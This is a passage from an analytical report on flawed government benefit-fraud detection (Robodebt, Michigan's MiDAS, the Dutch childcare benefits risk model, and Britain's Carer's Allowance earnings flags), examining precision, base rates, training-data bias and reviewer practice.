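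In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made to the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

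Evidence uncovered by the Royal Commission had meanwhile reopened the class action. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the original settlement and approved a new one, in Beach's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The amended case raised misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In the summary, the judge called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

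### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further than Australia by using its system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency made 53,633 fraud findings with it. In some cases the computer made the finding and set the penalty alone, while in others staff had some part in the decision.

The agency later re-reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these, upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Across both groups, it reversed 27,837 of the 36,881 findings it reviewed, or 75%.

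The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, or at least that the agency could not sustain, so the precision of the computer's findings was about 7%. People often call the 93% an error rate, and some mistake it for the false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants who were accused. To calculate that rate, one would need to know how many honest claimants there were. If there were 500,000, the 20,965 reversed findings would give a false positive rate of about 4%, and if there were a million, about 2%.

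The agency explained that in 72% of the reversals in the second group, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as the Australian scheme had averaged income. Suppose a worker earns US$3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other seven. Averaging shows wages of US$300 in each of the 13 weeks, so the worker seems to have hidden earnings while on benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the use of averaging to establish that someone had worked while claiming.

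A further 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% the agency had received the relevant information after its decision but had not considered it. The agency concluded in only 5% of the reversals that there had been no overpayment. It also said that it owed refunds, totaling US$722,093, in just 13% of the reversed cases, because it had often collected nothing.

The 5% figure matters because a claimant whose fraud finding is reversed may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, and may still owe the money without the penalty. But the figure doesn't show that the other 95% were overpaid. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't, and in those cases nobody established what the claimant had earned. The breakdown also covers only cases with staff involvement, so it can't be applied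 to the 20,965 reversals in the first group.

### Whether a low base rate was to blame

A low base rate of fraud is not enough to explain both episodes. Fraud was probably rare in Australia, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes evidence that it was minuscule in the welfare system. But Robodebt alleged overpayments, whether or not anyone had been dishonest, and overpayments were common among the flags that staff had investigated in the past. In an earlier DHS matching programme, between 74% and 83% of discrepancies led to further action after staff had contacted the claimant. A monitor with that precision does not have a serious base-rate problem, at least among its highest-ranked flags.

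Averaging was a worse problem because it was not a valid test for people with uneven earnings. Take 1,000 people who each worked for half the year and claimed benefit for the other half, and whose employers reported their earnings as covering the whole year. Averaging gives all 1,000 a debt, however many of them hid earnings while on benefit. If 20 did, 98% of the debts go to people who owe nothing, and if 500 did, half do. Recall and the false positive rate are both 100%, so a flag does not change the probability that someone was overpaid. Payslips would have shown who had been overpaid in either case.

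The legal defect did not depend on the base rate. Even if every person on the list had been overpaid, DHS would still have lacked the evidence the law required, and the government would have had to withdraw the debts.

Removing review allowed the false debts to reach people. The Ombudsman found that the tax data, the matching and the selection rules were the same before and after 2015, and that only the investigation had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the later cases came from further down the ranking, where overpayments were probably rarer or smaller. But if officers had investigated those cases in the old way, the main result would have been more reviews that found nothing. That would have wasted the department's money and some of the claimants' time, without creating hundreds of thousands of debts.

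A low base rate therefore probably made Robodebt worse as it expanded, but it is a poor explanation for the scheme's failure. It may explain more in Michigan, where the agency was looking for fraud and upheld only 7% of the computer's findings. Even there, averaging caused most of the reversals for which the agency published a cause.

Adding people to the process was not enough to fix this. In 2015–16, Australian staff calculated the averages by hand without employers' payroll records, and the debts had the same flaw as those the computer produced a year later. In Michigan, staff took part in every finding in the second group, yet the agency reversed nearly half of those it reviewed. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also happened in a system with human reviewers.

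## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: inquiries into a system with human reviewers

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare and claim part of the cost back from the state. The benefits office, then a branch of the tax authority, paid this benefit in advance and settled the exact amount after the year ended. For years it made parents repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, for minor faults or no fault at all. A case study from the University of Antwerp estimates that this happened to about 35,000 parents. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month.

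The scandal involved three different practices, and staff took part in all of them, though people often blame an algorithm. The benefits office used a risk score to choose claims for review, investigated all the customers of suspect childcare agencies, and applied a rule that required full repayment for small faults.

### How a small fault became a full repayment

The state reimbursed a third of childcare costs for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families, and parents had to pay the rest. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office could reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments if parents paid their share late or incompletely, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract.

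Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and a low-income family receives 96% of that, or €11,520, in benefits. The parents owe the remaining €480 but pay only €380. If the office had reimbursed 96% of the €11,900 that the agency received, the family would have had to return €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to return the full €11,520. A high-income family with the same bill and shortfall would have received about €4,000 and had to repay that amount.

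Amnesty reports that if the office already regarded a parent as a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a label of "intent or gross negligence" without checking what the parent had intended. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments.

According to the University of Antwerp case study, the rule came from a law that kept the office from reducing a repayment in proportion to the fault, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading several times. The office followed this reading until October 2019. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that it now considered this application of the law too strict (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

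The rule also makes precision a poor measure of how well the system worked. A reviewer who noticed the missing €100 had found a real fault, so the flag was correct, but the family lost €11,520.

### Investigating everyone at a childcare agency

In 2013 the tax authority set up a fraud team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to look for "facilitators", people who organised fraud on behalf of many claimants. The team often suspected the owners of childcare agencies. The best source on its methods is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

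An investigation began with a tip from the police, a local health service or another part of the tax authority. For example, a childminder's recorded hours might be inconsistent, or somebody might have logged in to several parents' accounts from one internet address within a short time. Staff then retrieved data on all the parents concerned, including their nationalities, and summarised them in a document called a quick scan. The people at a fortnightly meeting chose the next step. They had no fixed policy for this and relied mainly on their experience.

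The office could then review the claims of all the parents, usually the customers of the agency under investigation. The evidence against most of them was that they used the same agency. If an agency's owner had forged contracts for 20 of 200 families, the office would have good reason to check all 200, but no reason to presume that the other 180 had done anything wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and found it disproportionately harsh. A government advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

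The office sometimes used nationality to widen the group further. It told the data protection authority that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighbourhood, could indicate organised abuse. In January 2014 the office responded to a tip about false tax deductions for gifts, which involved 120 to 150 people and an internet address at a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Staff retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 people who had claimed childcare benefit. Their quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that location was a more likely explanation.

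Amnesty and the University of Antwerp describe this as an investigation of all 6,047 people. The tax authority said it did only the data search and quick scan, but the data protection authority could not confirm this. Either way, suspicion of at most 150 people led to a search covering at least 40 times as many.

A second search, in February 2014, followed a report that two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. It returned 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit. According to a later evaluation by the office, the office considered 246 applicants risky and decided to summon them to a service desk. If all 246 came from that search, the office treated about two-thirds of the Bulgarian applicants it returned as suspect after a report about two identity numbers.

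### The risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office's risk classification model scored individual applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit every month, shortly before payment. It did not look for organised groups. It was supposed to find applications likely to contain mistakes, whether dishonest or not, so that parents would not build up large debts.

The model used several dozen indicators. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from November of that year, gives examples including income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Developers gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications, from which it calculated each indicator's weight. It then gave each new application a score between 0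 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, and applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry gave two reasons for including the indicator. Staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, some of whom had difficulty applying. The office was also reacting to the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

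Nationality can affect a person's right to childcare benefit only because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore judged the use of nationality unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister. A second indicator measured how long someone had held a Dutch citizen service number. Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that this too could be linked to nationality.

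The number of applications sent for review depended on how many staff were available. When few were free, they received only the applications with the very highest scores. The data protection authority reports that the model passed on the top 100 each month, but also that the office in principle reviewed everything scoring above 0.8. The office's own figures are higher than 100 a month. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024, reports that the model selected 26,054 childcare applications between 2014 and 2019, an average of about 367 a month.

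By default, the office held these applications until someone had reviewed them. New applicants received nothing during this wait, which could last from one month to several. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount, but not the increase they had requested. In November 2019 the office stopped using the model because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

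### What the reviewers knew and did

According to the official records, an employee decided every case. This contradicts the University of Antwerp case study, which states that parents whom the model flagged lost their benefit without any human assessment. The question is why having an employee decide each case gave parents so little protection.

Amnesty found that reviewers were not told why an application had scored high, and according to the ministry's letter of November 2021, they did not see the score either. Hiding the score can be sensible, and DWP does it too, but without an explanation the Dutch reviewers could not focus on what had made an application look unusual. If they had known that the reason was childcare far from home, for example, a phone call might have established that it was close to the parent's work. Instead they checked the application against the legal conditions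 in general, and sometimes asked for complete records covering a long period. Each additional document was another chance to find a fault, and under the all-or-nothing rule a fault would cost the parent the whole benefit.

The 2024 analysis gives the results for childcare benefit.

| Result of the review | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
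| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 1,813 | 7% |

Of the reviews, 63% ended in a lower benefit or none. Of these cuts, 55% were larger than €5,000 a year, though the parents had not necessarily received all of that money yet. The 63% may overstate the hit rate, because the office could stop a benefit without establishing that the parent was not entitled to it. It asked for evidence by letter in 18,306 cases, and in 7,946 of them the parent sent none.

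A later study by the office, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), covered 100 childcare claims that reviewers had stopped after the model selected them. The office had sent a letter to the parents in 92 of these cases, and 88 had not replied fully. The law required a reminder before the benefit could stop, but only six of the 88 got one. In some of the office's procedures, staff sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time.

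So most of these 100 parents lost the benefit after an incomplete reply or none. Some had probably claimed money they were not entitled to. Others may have moved, misunderstood the letter or sent papers that the office lost, which the ministry admits happened. As in Robodebt, the office treated a failure to reply as evidence against the claimant. Reviewers telephoned the parent, or someone else such as the childcare provider, in only 16% of the 600 childcare cases in the study.

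Amnesty reports that when parents who did respond asked which information was incorrect or missing, the office consistently refused to explain. The 26,054 selections led to only 1,619 formal objections. In the office's sample, however, parents won 46 of the 67 cases (69%) in which they objected or asked for a revision. The sample does not represent all selections, but this success rate suggests that many decisions would have been overturned if reviewed again.

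Reviewers also worked for an office that needed to recover money, as both Amnesty and OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describe. The office had received a larger budget in 2013 on condition that it reduced fraud, and it had to recover enough to cover the cost of its new methods. A reviewer who closed a case without finding anything did not help cover that cost.

### How reviewers' verdicts trained the model

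The model's first training examples came mainly from applications that staff had already reviewed, including cases from a register of fraud signals. The office later added the verdicts on applications the model had selected and on people on a watch list, whose every application or change went to a reviewer. An employee decided who went on this list, and the ministry could not explain why it included some people in the fraud register but not others.

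Training data like these can create bias in two ways. First, staff may look harder for faults in one group. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them without Dutch nationality, and 10% of applications in each group are faulty. Staff investigate half of the non-Dutch applicants and a tenth of the Dutch applicants. They find 50 faulty applications in the first group and 90 in the second, so non-Dutch applicants make up 10% of all applicants but account for 36% of the known faults. If developers compare these faulty applications with a representative sample of correct ones, the model will estimate that the odds of a fault are five times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

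Developers can correct this fairly easily. If they also include the correct applications from the same investigations (450 non-Dutch and 810 Dutch), the difference disappears. The Dutch office did use both correct and incorrect examples, and it added some applications chosen at random.

Biased verdicts are harder to correct. Suppose that 10% of applications are still wrong in both groups, but 30% of non-Dutch applicants with sound claims fail to send the right papers in time, compared with 10% of Dutch ones. If reviewers record every incomplete reply as a fault, 37% of non-Dutch applications and 19% of Dutch ones will appear to be wrong. Selecting cases at random does not help, because reviewers judge those cases the same way. The model then sends them more non-Dutch applicants, and the new verdicts seem to confirm that it was right to do so.

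The University of Antwerp case study argues that human targeting of foreigners entered the model through its training data. This is plausible, since the office trained the model on verdicts that depended heavily on paperwork, and staff knew that some foreign applicants struggled with it. But the weight of the nationality indicator fell over time as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. In October 2018 the office removed the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer improved the predictions. The tax authority attributes this change to better public information and a better application form.

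The office later examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month in 2019, after the indicator had been removed. People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented, as were single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributes part of this pattern to low-income families receiving the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. Other indicators, such as income or the age of the citizen service number, could have had much the same effect as using nationality directly.

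### How much of the harm came from the model

The benefits office's 2024 study found no evidence that reviewers were harsher on parents the model had selected than on others. Employees who had not handled the model's cases compared 600 childcare files the model had selected with 600 the office had selected because the benefit was large. Two professors checked the design and the results.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
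|---|---|---|
| Reviewer telephoned the parent or someone else | 16% | 13% |
| No full reply, where the office had sent a letter | 49% | 39% |
| Reminder sent after no full reply | 32% | 7% |
| Reviewer marked the parent for manual review in future | 39% | 31% |
| Parent later recognised as a victim of the scandal | 29% | 29% |

The last row leaves out the 100 files in each group that the office had chosen because the parent was a recognised victim. Its figures are almost identical, at 146 and 145 out of 500. They do not rule out harm by the model itself. By design, both groups contained the same number of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits, so the study could not show whether selection by the model made a bad outcome more likely. Both groups had also gone through a review, which a parent whom neither method selected might have avoided.

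The study does support the narrower conclusion that everyone was treated badly after selection. Reminders were even rarer in the comparison group. A parent could lose the benefit in the same way whether a model, a simple limit on the amount or a tip about an agency had triggered the review.

The model selected 20,022 people for a childcare review between 2014 and 2019. By January 2024, the office had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, at least provisionally. That is more than one in five of those selected, but only about an eighth of the 35,000 parents who were affected, by the University of Antwerp's estimate. Even this share may overstate the harm the model caused, because some of these parents may have suffered from a CAF investigation or another check. But it leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and any harm from scores that the office used for other purposes.

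The ministry gave conflicting accounts of those other uses. In December 2021 it told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 it corrected this and said that a screening team had received the scores and could pass them on to CAF investigators. Before Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its 2020 report, the tax authority had told the regulator that CAF used the scores to add information to tips, but not to choose cases. An outside review in 2023 found that sharing scores with joint investigation teams had not directly led the office to cut or stop benefits.

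OpenGlobalRights places the root causes in politics, especially a climate in which the government treated poor people and immigrants as suspects. There is a good case for giving politics and law most of the blame. The office was already making mistaken repayment demands in the late 2000s, before the model existed. The all-or-nothing rule made the sums ruinous, and the courts let it stand for years. Even Amnesty's report, which is about the model, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

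The model probably had more effect on which parents suffered than on how many. The number of staff limited how many applications could be reviewed, so without the model the same employees would presumably have reviewed other applications under the same rule. A random selection would have included more parents with high incomes, who had less to repay and could repay it more easily. The model instead directed reviews towards single parents, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. It also criticised the office for failing to correct for bias and for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

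### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received the money. Others faced years of waiting because the procedure was complicated and the political requirements kept changing. The University of Antwerp case study compares the €500 million compensation fund with the estimated €10 million the state lost in the Bulgarian fraud.

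Parents can receive this compensation if a review after selection by the model harmed them. The government has treated payment for the selection itself as a separate question, and in a 2024 study it left open whether people should receive any. The benefits office has meanwhile developed a new selection model. In May 2025, before the new model went into regular use, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), the state secretary responsible for benefits, wrote to parliament that the office's criteria prevent the model from selecting any group more often unfairly or without an objective explanation.

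## Carer's Allowance in Britain: audits of a system that left half its flags unread

Dutch parents suffered when reviewers found small faults in their claims. British carers faced a similar all-or-nothing rule, but many of their debts grew because nobody had reviewed their cases. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), sent the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) data on carers who might be earning too much. DWP investigated some of these cases and kept paying the allowance in the rest.

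Carer's Allowance is a weekly benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone who receives a disability benefit. In 2023–24 DWP paid £3.7 billion to about 902,000 carers, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024).

### A penny over the limit

Carers can do paid work and still receive the allowance if their weekly earnings, after deducting tax, National Insurance, half of any pension contributions and certain expenses, stay within a limit. Lanyon (2026), in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, gives the current limit as £204 and the allowance as £86.45 a week. A carer who earns a penny a week over the limit gains 52p a year in wages but loses the whole allowance, worth £4,495.40 a year.

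Carers who earn more than the limit without telling DWP keep receiving the allowance and must later repay all of it. At the 2024–25 rate of £81.90 a week, a carer who earns £1 too much every week owes £81.90 if DWP notices after one week, about £1,065 after three months and £4,259 after a year. The excess earnings over that year total £52. DWP often adds a £50 penalty for negligence.

Many carers could not have spotted the mistake themselves. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that carers could learn from official guidance that DWP might average their earnings, but not over what period. Staff said they almost never averaged earnings. A carer whose hours changed from week to week therefore had no way of knowing what to report.

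Overpayments were common. Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined Carer's Allowance with paid work, and it examined only about half of its flags.

### From 380 cases a month to half the flags

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance* (2019) reports that between 2016 and 2018, DWP's monthly comparison with HMRC's payroll data produced an average of 3,220 cases a month worth investigating. DWP assigned eight people to investigate about 380 of these a month, or 12%. Of the cases they investigated, 39% involved an overpayment. DWP's internal auditors found that with enough staff to investigate every match, the department would have stopped overpayments sooner for about two-thirds of carers with earnings-related debts above £2,500.

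DWP was much stricter with carers who reported a change themselves. Officials usually suspended the allowance while they worked out whether the change mattered, and in November 2018 they had 104,000 changes waiting. Some cases took months or even years. A carer who reported a pay rise could therefore lose the allowance during the wait, while one who didn't report it and was flagged only by payroll data would probably keep the allowance and build up a debt.

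In September 2018 DWP introduced the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service, which sends a notice whenever HMRC's data show a carer's pay above the limit. The next table shows what happened to a year of these notices, using National Audit Office figures.

| Stage, 2022–23 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices from HMRC data | about 1.9 million |
| Notices left after checks on net pay and priority | about 386,000 |
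| Flags, after DWP grouped notices about the same carer | 107,500 |
| Flags investigated | 50,000 (47% of flags) |
| Overpayments found or prevented | 12,600 (25% of flags investigated) |

The 25% figure understates how often the flags were right, because staff closed a case without a finding if DWP had already acted on other information or if the claim had ended before they reviewed the flag. In other cases the flag was false, for example because the carer's expenses brought the earnings back under the limit.

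DWP first expected the new system to produce 380,000 flags a year, then revised the rules and cut the forecast to 75,000. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament gives few details, but mentions changes to how the rules treated fluctuating income, one-off payments and irregular payments. A single bonus is weak evidence that a carer regularly earns too much, so the change may have removed mainly false flags. The answer does not estimate how many flags on real overpayments it also removed.

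Even the lower forecast required each of the 33 staff to deal with about 190 flags a month, up from 47. DWP expected that some flags would not need a full investigation. In 2022–23, however, 64 staff dealt with about 65 flags a month each. They could have read every flag that year at the planned rate.

### Why DWP stopped at half

Before 2018 DWP lacked the staff to keep up, and it planned from the beginning to process only half the flags from the new system. Sayce reports that the Treasury approved DWP's "Spend to Save" business case, which covered the technology and enough staff to process that 50%. The government's internal auditors later found that DWP had set staffing levels to meet a target for reducing benefit spending, which it could meet by investigating about half the flags.

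A savings target is a poor way to decide when to stop reviewing flags, because reaching it doesn't show whether the next review would be worth its cost. In 2022–23 the investigations cost £2.17 million, or about £43 per flag. DWP estimated that they saved £33.0 million, or about £2,600 for each overpayment found or prevented. At those values, a review pays for itself if one flag in 60 leads staff to find or prevent an overpayment, and the actual rate was one in four.

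The unread flags may have been less valuable than the ones staff read, but leaving them would have made sense only if they were far less valuable. Reading all 57,400 would have cost about £2.5 million. If they had been half as productive as the others, each £1 spent would still have saved more than £7. DWP told the auditors that it would have had to take staff from other work. That would have been a real loss, but the other work would have had to be very valuable to be a better use of their time.

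The business case also gave DWP little reason to act quickly, because it counted overpayments recovered as well as those prevented. If DWP finds an overpayment after two years, the carer has already spent the money and owes about £8,500. If DWP then recovers it all, the public accounts lose little beyond the cost of collection. An early review would have prevented almost all of the carer's debt, but the business case put no value on that.

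### How flags waited and expired

A computer ranked the flags, and staff had to take whichever one it gave them next. According to Sayce, the ranking used only the type of notice (a carer's first wages or earnings above the limit) and how often the employer paid the carer. It ignored how far earnings exceeded the limit and how much they fluctuated. DWP explained that the size of the excess does not affect entitlement, because a carer who exceeds the limit by any amount loses the whole allowance.

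The ranking ignored how far a carer's earnings exceeded the limit. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the excess doesn't affect the size of a debt, but it does help to predict whether there is a debt at all. Deducting the cost of a uniform or replacement care may bring a carer who seems to be £3 over the limit back under it, but probably not one who is £200 over. The ranking also ignored how long the earnings had been too high, which largely determines how much a carer owes under such a rule.

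The system deleted a flag if nobody investigated it within 187 days, but a new notice about the same carer restarted the count. A flag on a carer who went over the limit once could therefore be deleted before anyone looked at it, while a flag on a carer who went over every month might never expire and never reach the top of the queue. Sayce heard of one flag that had been waiting for more than five years. If DWP overpaid that carer every week for five years, the debt would be between about £17,000 and £21,000, based on the weekly rates for 2019 and 2024.

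Each new notice was further evidence of a continuing overpayment, but it only stopped the flag from expiring. DWP could have used it to move the flag up the queue. Deletion also made the shortage of reviewers less visible, because expired flags didn't add to the backlog. DWP told Sayce that it would extend the limit to 365 days.

When a caseworker finally opened a flag, they checked all the available earnings data, which went back to 2019, and not just the payslip that had triggered the flag. One flag could therefore lead to a repayment demand covering up to six years.

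### What happened when DWP read more flags

In 2024–25 DWP processed 76% of its flags, up from about half. If the ranking had worked, the additional flags should have been less likely to reveal an overpayment, so the share of processed flags that revealed one should have fallen. Sayce reports that this share stayed similar to recent years and doubts that the ranking had picked out the most productive flags.

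| Year | Share of flags investigated | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 9% | 39% |
| 2019–20 | 39% | 38% |
| 2020–21 | 52% | 19% |
| 2021–22 | 48% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 47% | 25% |
| 2023–24 (nine months) | 52% | 30% |
| 2024–25 | 76% | "similar to recent years" |

The comparison provides some evidence, but it can detect only large differences. Precision averaged about 28% over the three years before the increase. If the additional flags had revealed no overpayments, it would have fallen to about 18%, which Sayce would surely have noticed. If they had revealed overpayments half as often as the others, it would have fallen only to about 23%. Precision had varied between 25% and 30% in those three years, and Sayce gives no exact figure for 2024–25. The ranking therefore probably did not work very well, but it could have worked moderately well.

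Precision also changes for reasons unrelated to ranking. Between 2019–20 and 2020–21, it halved to 19% while the share of flags investigated rose from 39% to 52%. The additional reviews can't explain the whole drop, because precision would have fallen only to about 29% even if they had all found nothing. The pandemic may be responsible, since it disrupted people's work and DWP moved staff to other tasks.

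Something similar could have hidden a fall in precision in 2024–25. In October 2024 DWP began prompting staff to link new claims to HMRC's data, a step they had sometimes missed. Flags on the claims linked as a result may have been unusually likely to reveal overpayments. Faster reviews could also have raised precision, because fewer claims would have ended, and fewer overpayments would have been found in other ways, before a caseworker opened the flag.

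It is also possible that the ranking separated a few very good flags from a few very bad ones and left most tied in the middle. It used only two facts, so it could hardly have done much more. Moving from 50% to 76% would then mostly have added flags like those staff were already reading.

DWP could have estimated the precision of the unread flags by investigating a random sample before deleting them. At £43 each, 400 reviews would have cost about £17,000 and given an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points. If the flags left unread in 2022–23 were as precise as the ones DWP read, they included about 14,500 overpayments. If they were half as precise, they included about 7,200. DWP may have found some of these overpayments later, after they had grown.

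### A text message instead of a review

From July to September 2024, DWP tried sending carers a text message when HMRC's data indicated they had exceeded the limit. It sent over 3,500 messages, received nearly 2,000 replies and identified about 2,500 overpayments. That is about seven overpayments for every ten messages, compared with about one for every four investigations in 2022–23.

Texting the carer seems a good response to a flag that staff would otherwise leave unread. A text costs almost nothing, so it can be worth sending even when an overpayment is unlikely, and it reaches the carer while the debt is still small. It is also much less dangerous than the Robodebt letters, as long as DWP does not treat a failure to reply as proof of a debt.

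However, the trial does not establish that texts take fewer resources than reviews. DWP identified more overpayments than it received replies, so staff presumably did much of the work themselves. Sayce reports that DWP considered the trial "resource intensive and inefficient" but was still testing other ways of using texts. The high success rate may also reflect which carers DWP chose to contact. Without a similar group who received no text, nobody can tell how many would have reported their earnings anyway.

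A text can also mislead carers if it tells them they have exceeded the limit before anyone has considered their expenses or averaged their earnings. Some may then give up work or an allowance they are entitled to. Asking them to check their earnings would be safer, provided the rules were clear enough for them to do so.

### The department's defence

Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs in January 2026 that the department examined half the flags because it was "only funded for 50%" (transcript in Beyond the Vote, *Work and Pensions Committee*, 2026). He argued that these checks had helped, since earnings-related overpayments had fallen from 2.1% in 2020 to 1.3%.

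This argument has some merit. Reading half the flags was much better than reading 12%, and the average new overpayment from all causes fell by a third between 2019–20 and 2023–24, from £1,471 to £988. But the funding covered only half the flags because DWP had asked for no more in its own business case. The committee's chair asked Schofield whether he had warned ministers about the consequences for carers, and he replied that DWP had been making a difference. In 2023–24 DWP still identified 339 new overpayments above £10,000.

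DWP also regarded the system as a second line of defence, since the law requires carers to report changes themselves. But in 2019 it had told MPs that the new system would help prevent overpayments. Sayce found that this and other statements led carers to expect that DWP was checking their earnings. A carer who heard nothing could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong, even though a flag might be waiting or have expired.

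The government's autumn 2024 budget gave DWP money to examine every new flag in 2025–26 and work through the old ones. By January 2026, Schofield said, DWP was dealing with new flags within days. Sayce welcomed the change but warned that DWP would have to keep enough staff on the work. The National Audit Office's *Work in progress* lists a follow-up study for the winter of 2026–27.

### Reassessing past cases

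Some of the overpayments DWP had found were not overpayments under the law. Its guidance on irregular earnings gave staff too little scope for averaging, so they refused to average earnings when the law allowed it. Officials in Australia made the opposite error, averaging earnings when the law did not allow it. Sayce criticised the 2020 version of DWP's guidance, and DWP has since accepted that its guidance was wrong from April 2015 to September 2025.

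DWP tested the corrected guidance on a sample of just under 1,000 cases and estimated that it would have changed the outcome for about 26,000 carers out of some 200,000 cases, which means about one case in eight was wrong. If the sample was random, the margin of error is roughly 4,000 carers either way. If the same share of the 12,600 findings in 2022–23 was wrong, precision was nearer 22% than 25%, though some of those debts would be reduced rather than cancelled.

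Reading every flag would not have prevented these mistakes, because the reviewers would have followed the same guidance. It would have produced more wrong debts, though most would have been smaller and carers could have challenged them sooner.

The reassessment began in April 2026. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Social Security and Disability* (2026), DWP has £75 million over three years to review more than 200,000 cases, and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. The budget comes to up to £375 per case, almost nine times the cost of an ordinary investigation in 2022–23. According to UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), the minister, Sir Stephen Timms, said in October 2026 that DWP already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases and that carers did not need to do anything.

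Most carers with debts will still have to repay them. In February 2025, about 87,000 people owed money for earning too much. Sayce wanted DWP to cancel every debt caused by unclear rules on averaging or expenses, but Schofield told MPs that the department would correct only the debts affected by its mistake on irregular earnings.

The penny rule will last until 2030–31. Under the replacement the government announced in October 2026, a carer will lose £1 of the allowance for each £1 earned above the limit. Someone who earns £1 a week too much for a year would then owe £52 instead of about £4,500. The amount DWP overpays will depend on how far earnings exceed the limit, so a ranking that ignores the size of the excess will no longer make sense even by DWP's own reasoning.

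## Pilots and comparison groups in benefit checks

DWP could have found out how useful its unread Carer's Allowance flags were by investigating a random sample of them. Two other British checks did use random samples. HMRC tried a new Child Benefit check on 200,000 randomly chosen claimants before expanding it. DWP sends its reviewers some randomly chosen requests for Universal Credit advances along with those its model flags as risky. Amsterdam instead tested a model on new welfare applications for a few months. HMRC's check is the best documented of the three, and its rollout went badly despite a good pilot.

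### HMRC's pilot with travel records

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so a family that moves abroad without telling anyone can keep receiving the money for years. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 2021 about using airline passenger records to find such families.

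The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC gave the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly selected claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 whose records suggested they had been absent for at least 12 weeks within the past year. HMRC dropped 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records for signs that the remaining claimants still worked in the UK, and removed another 527, or about 12% of the original 4,262.

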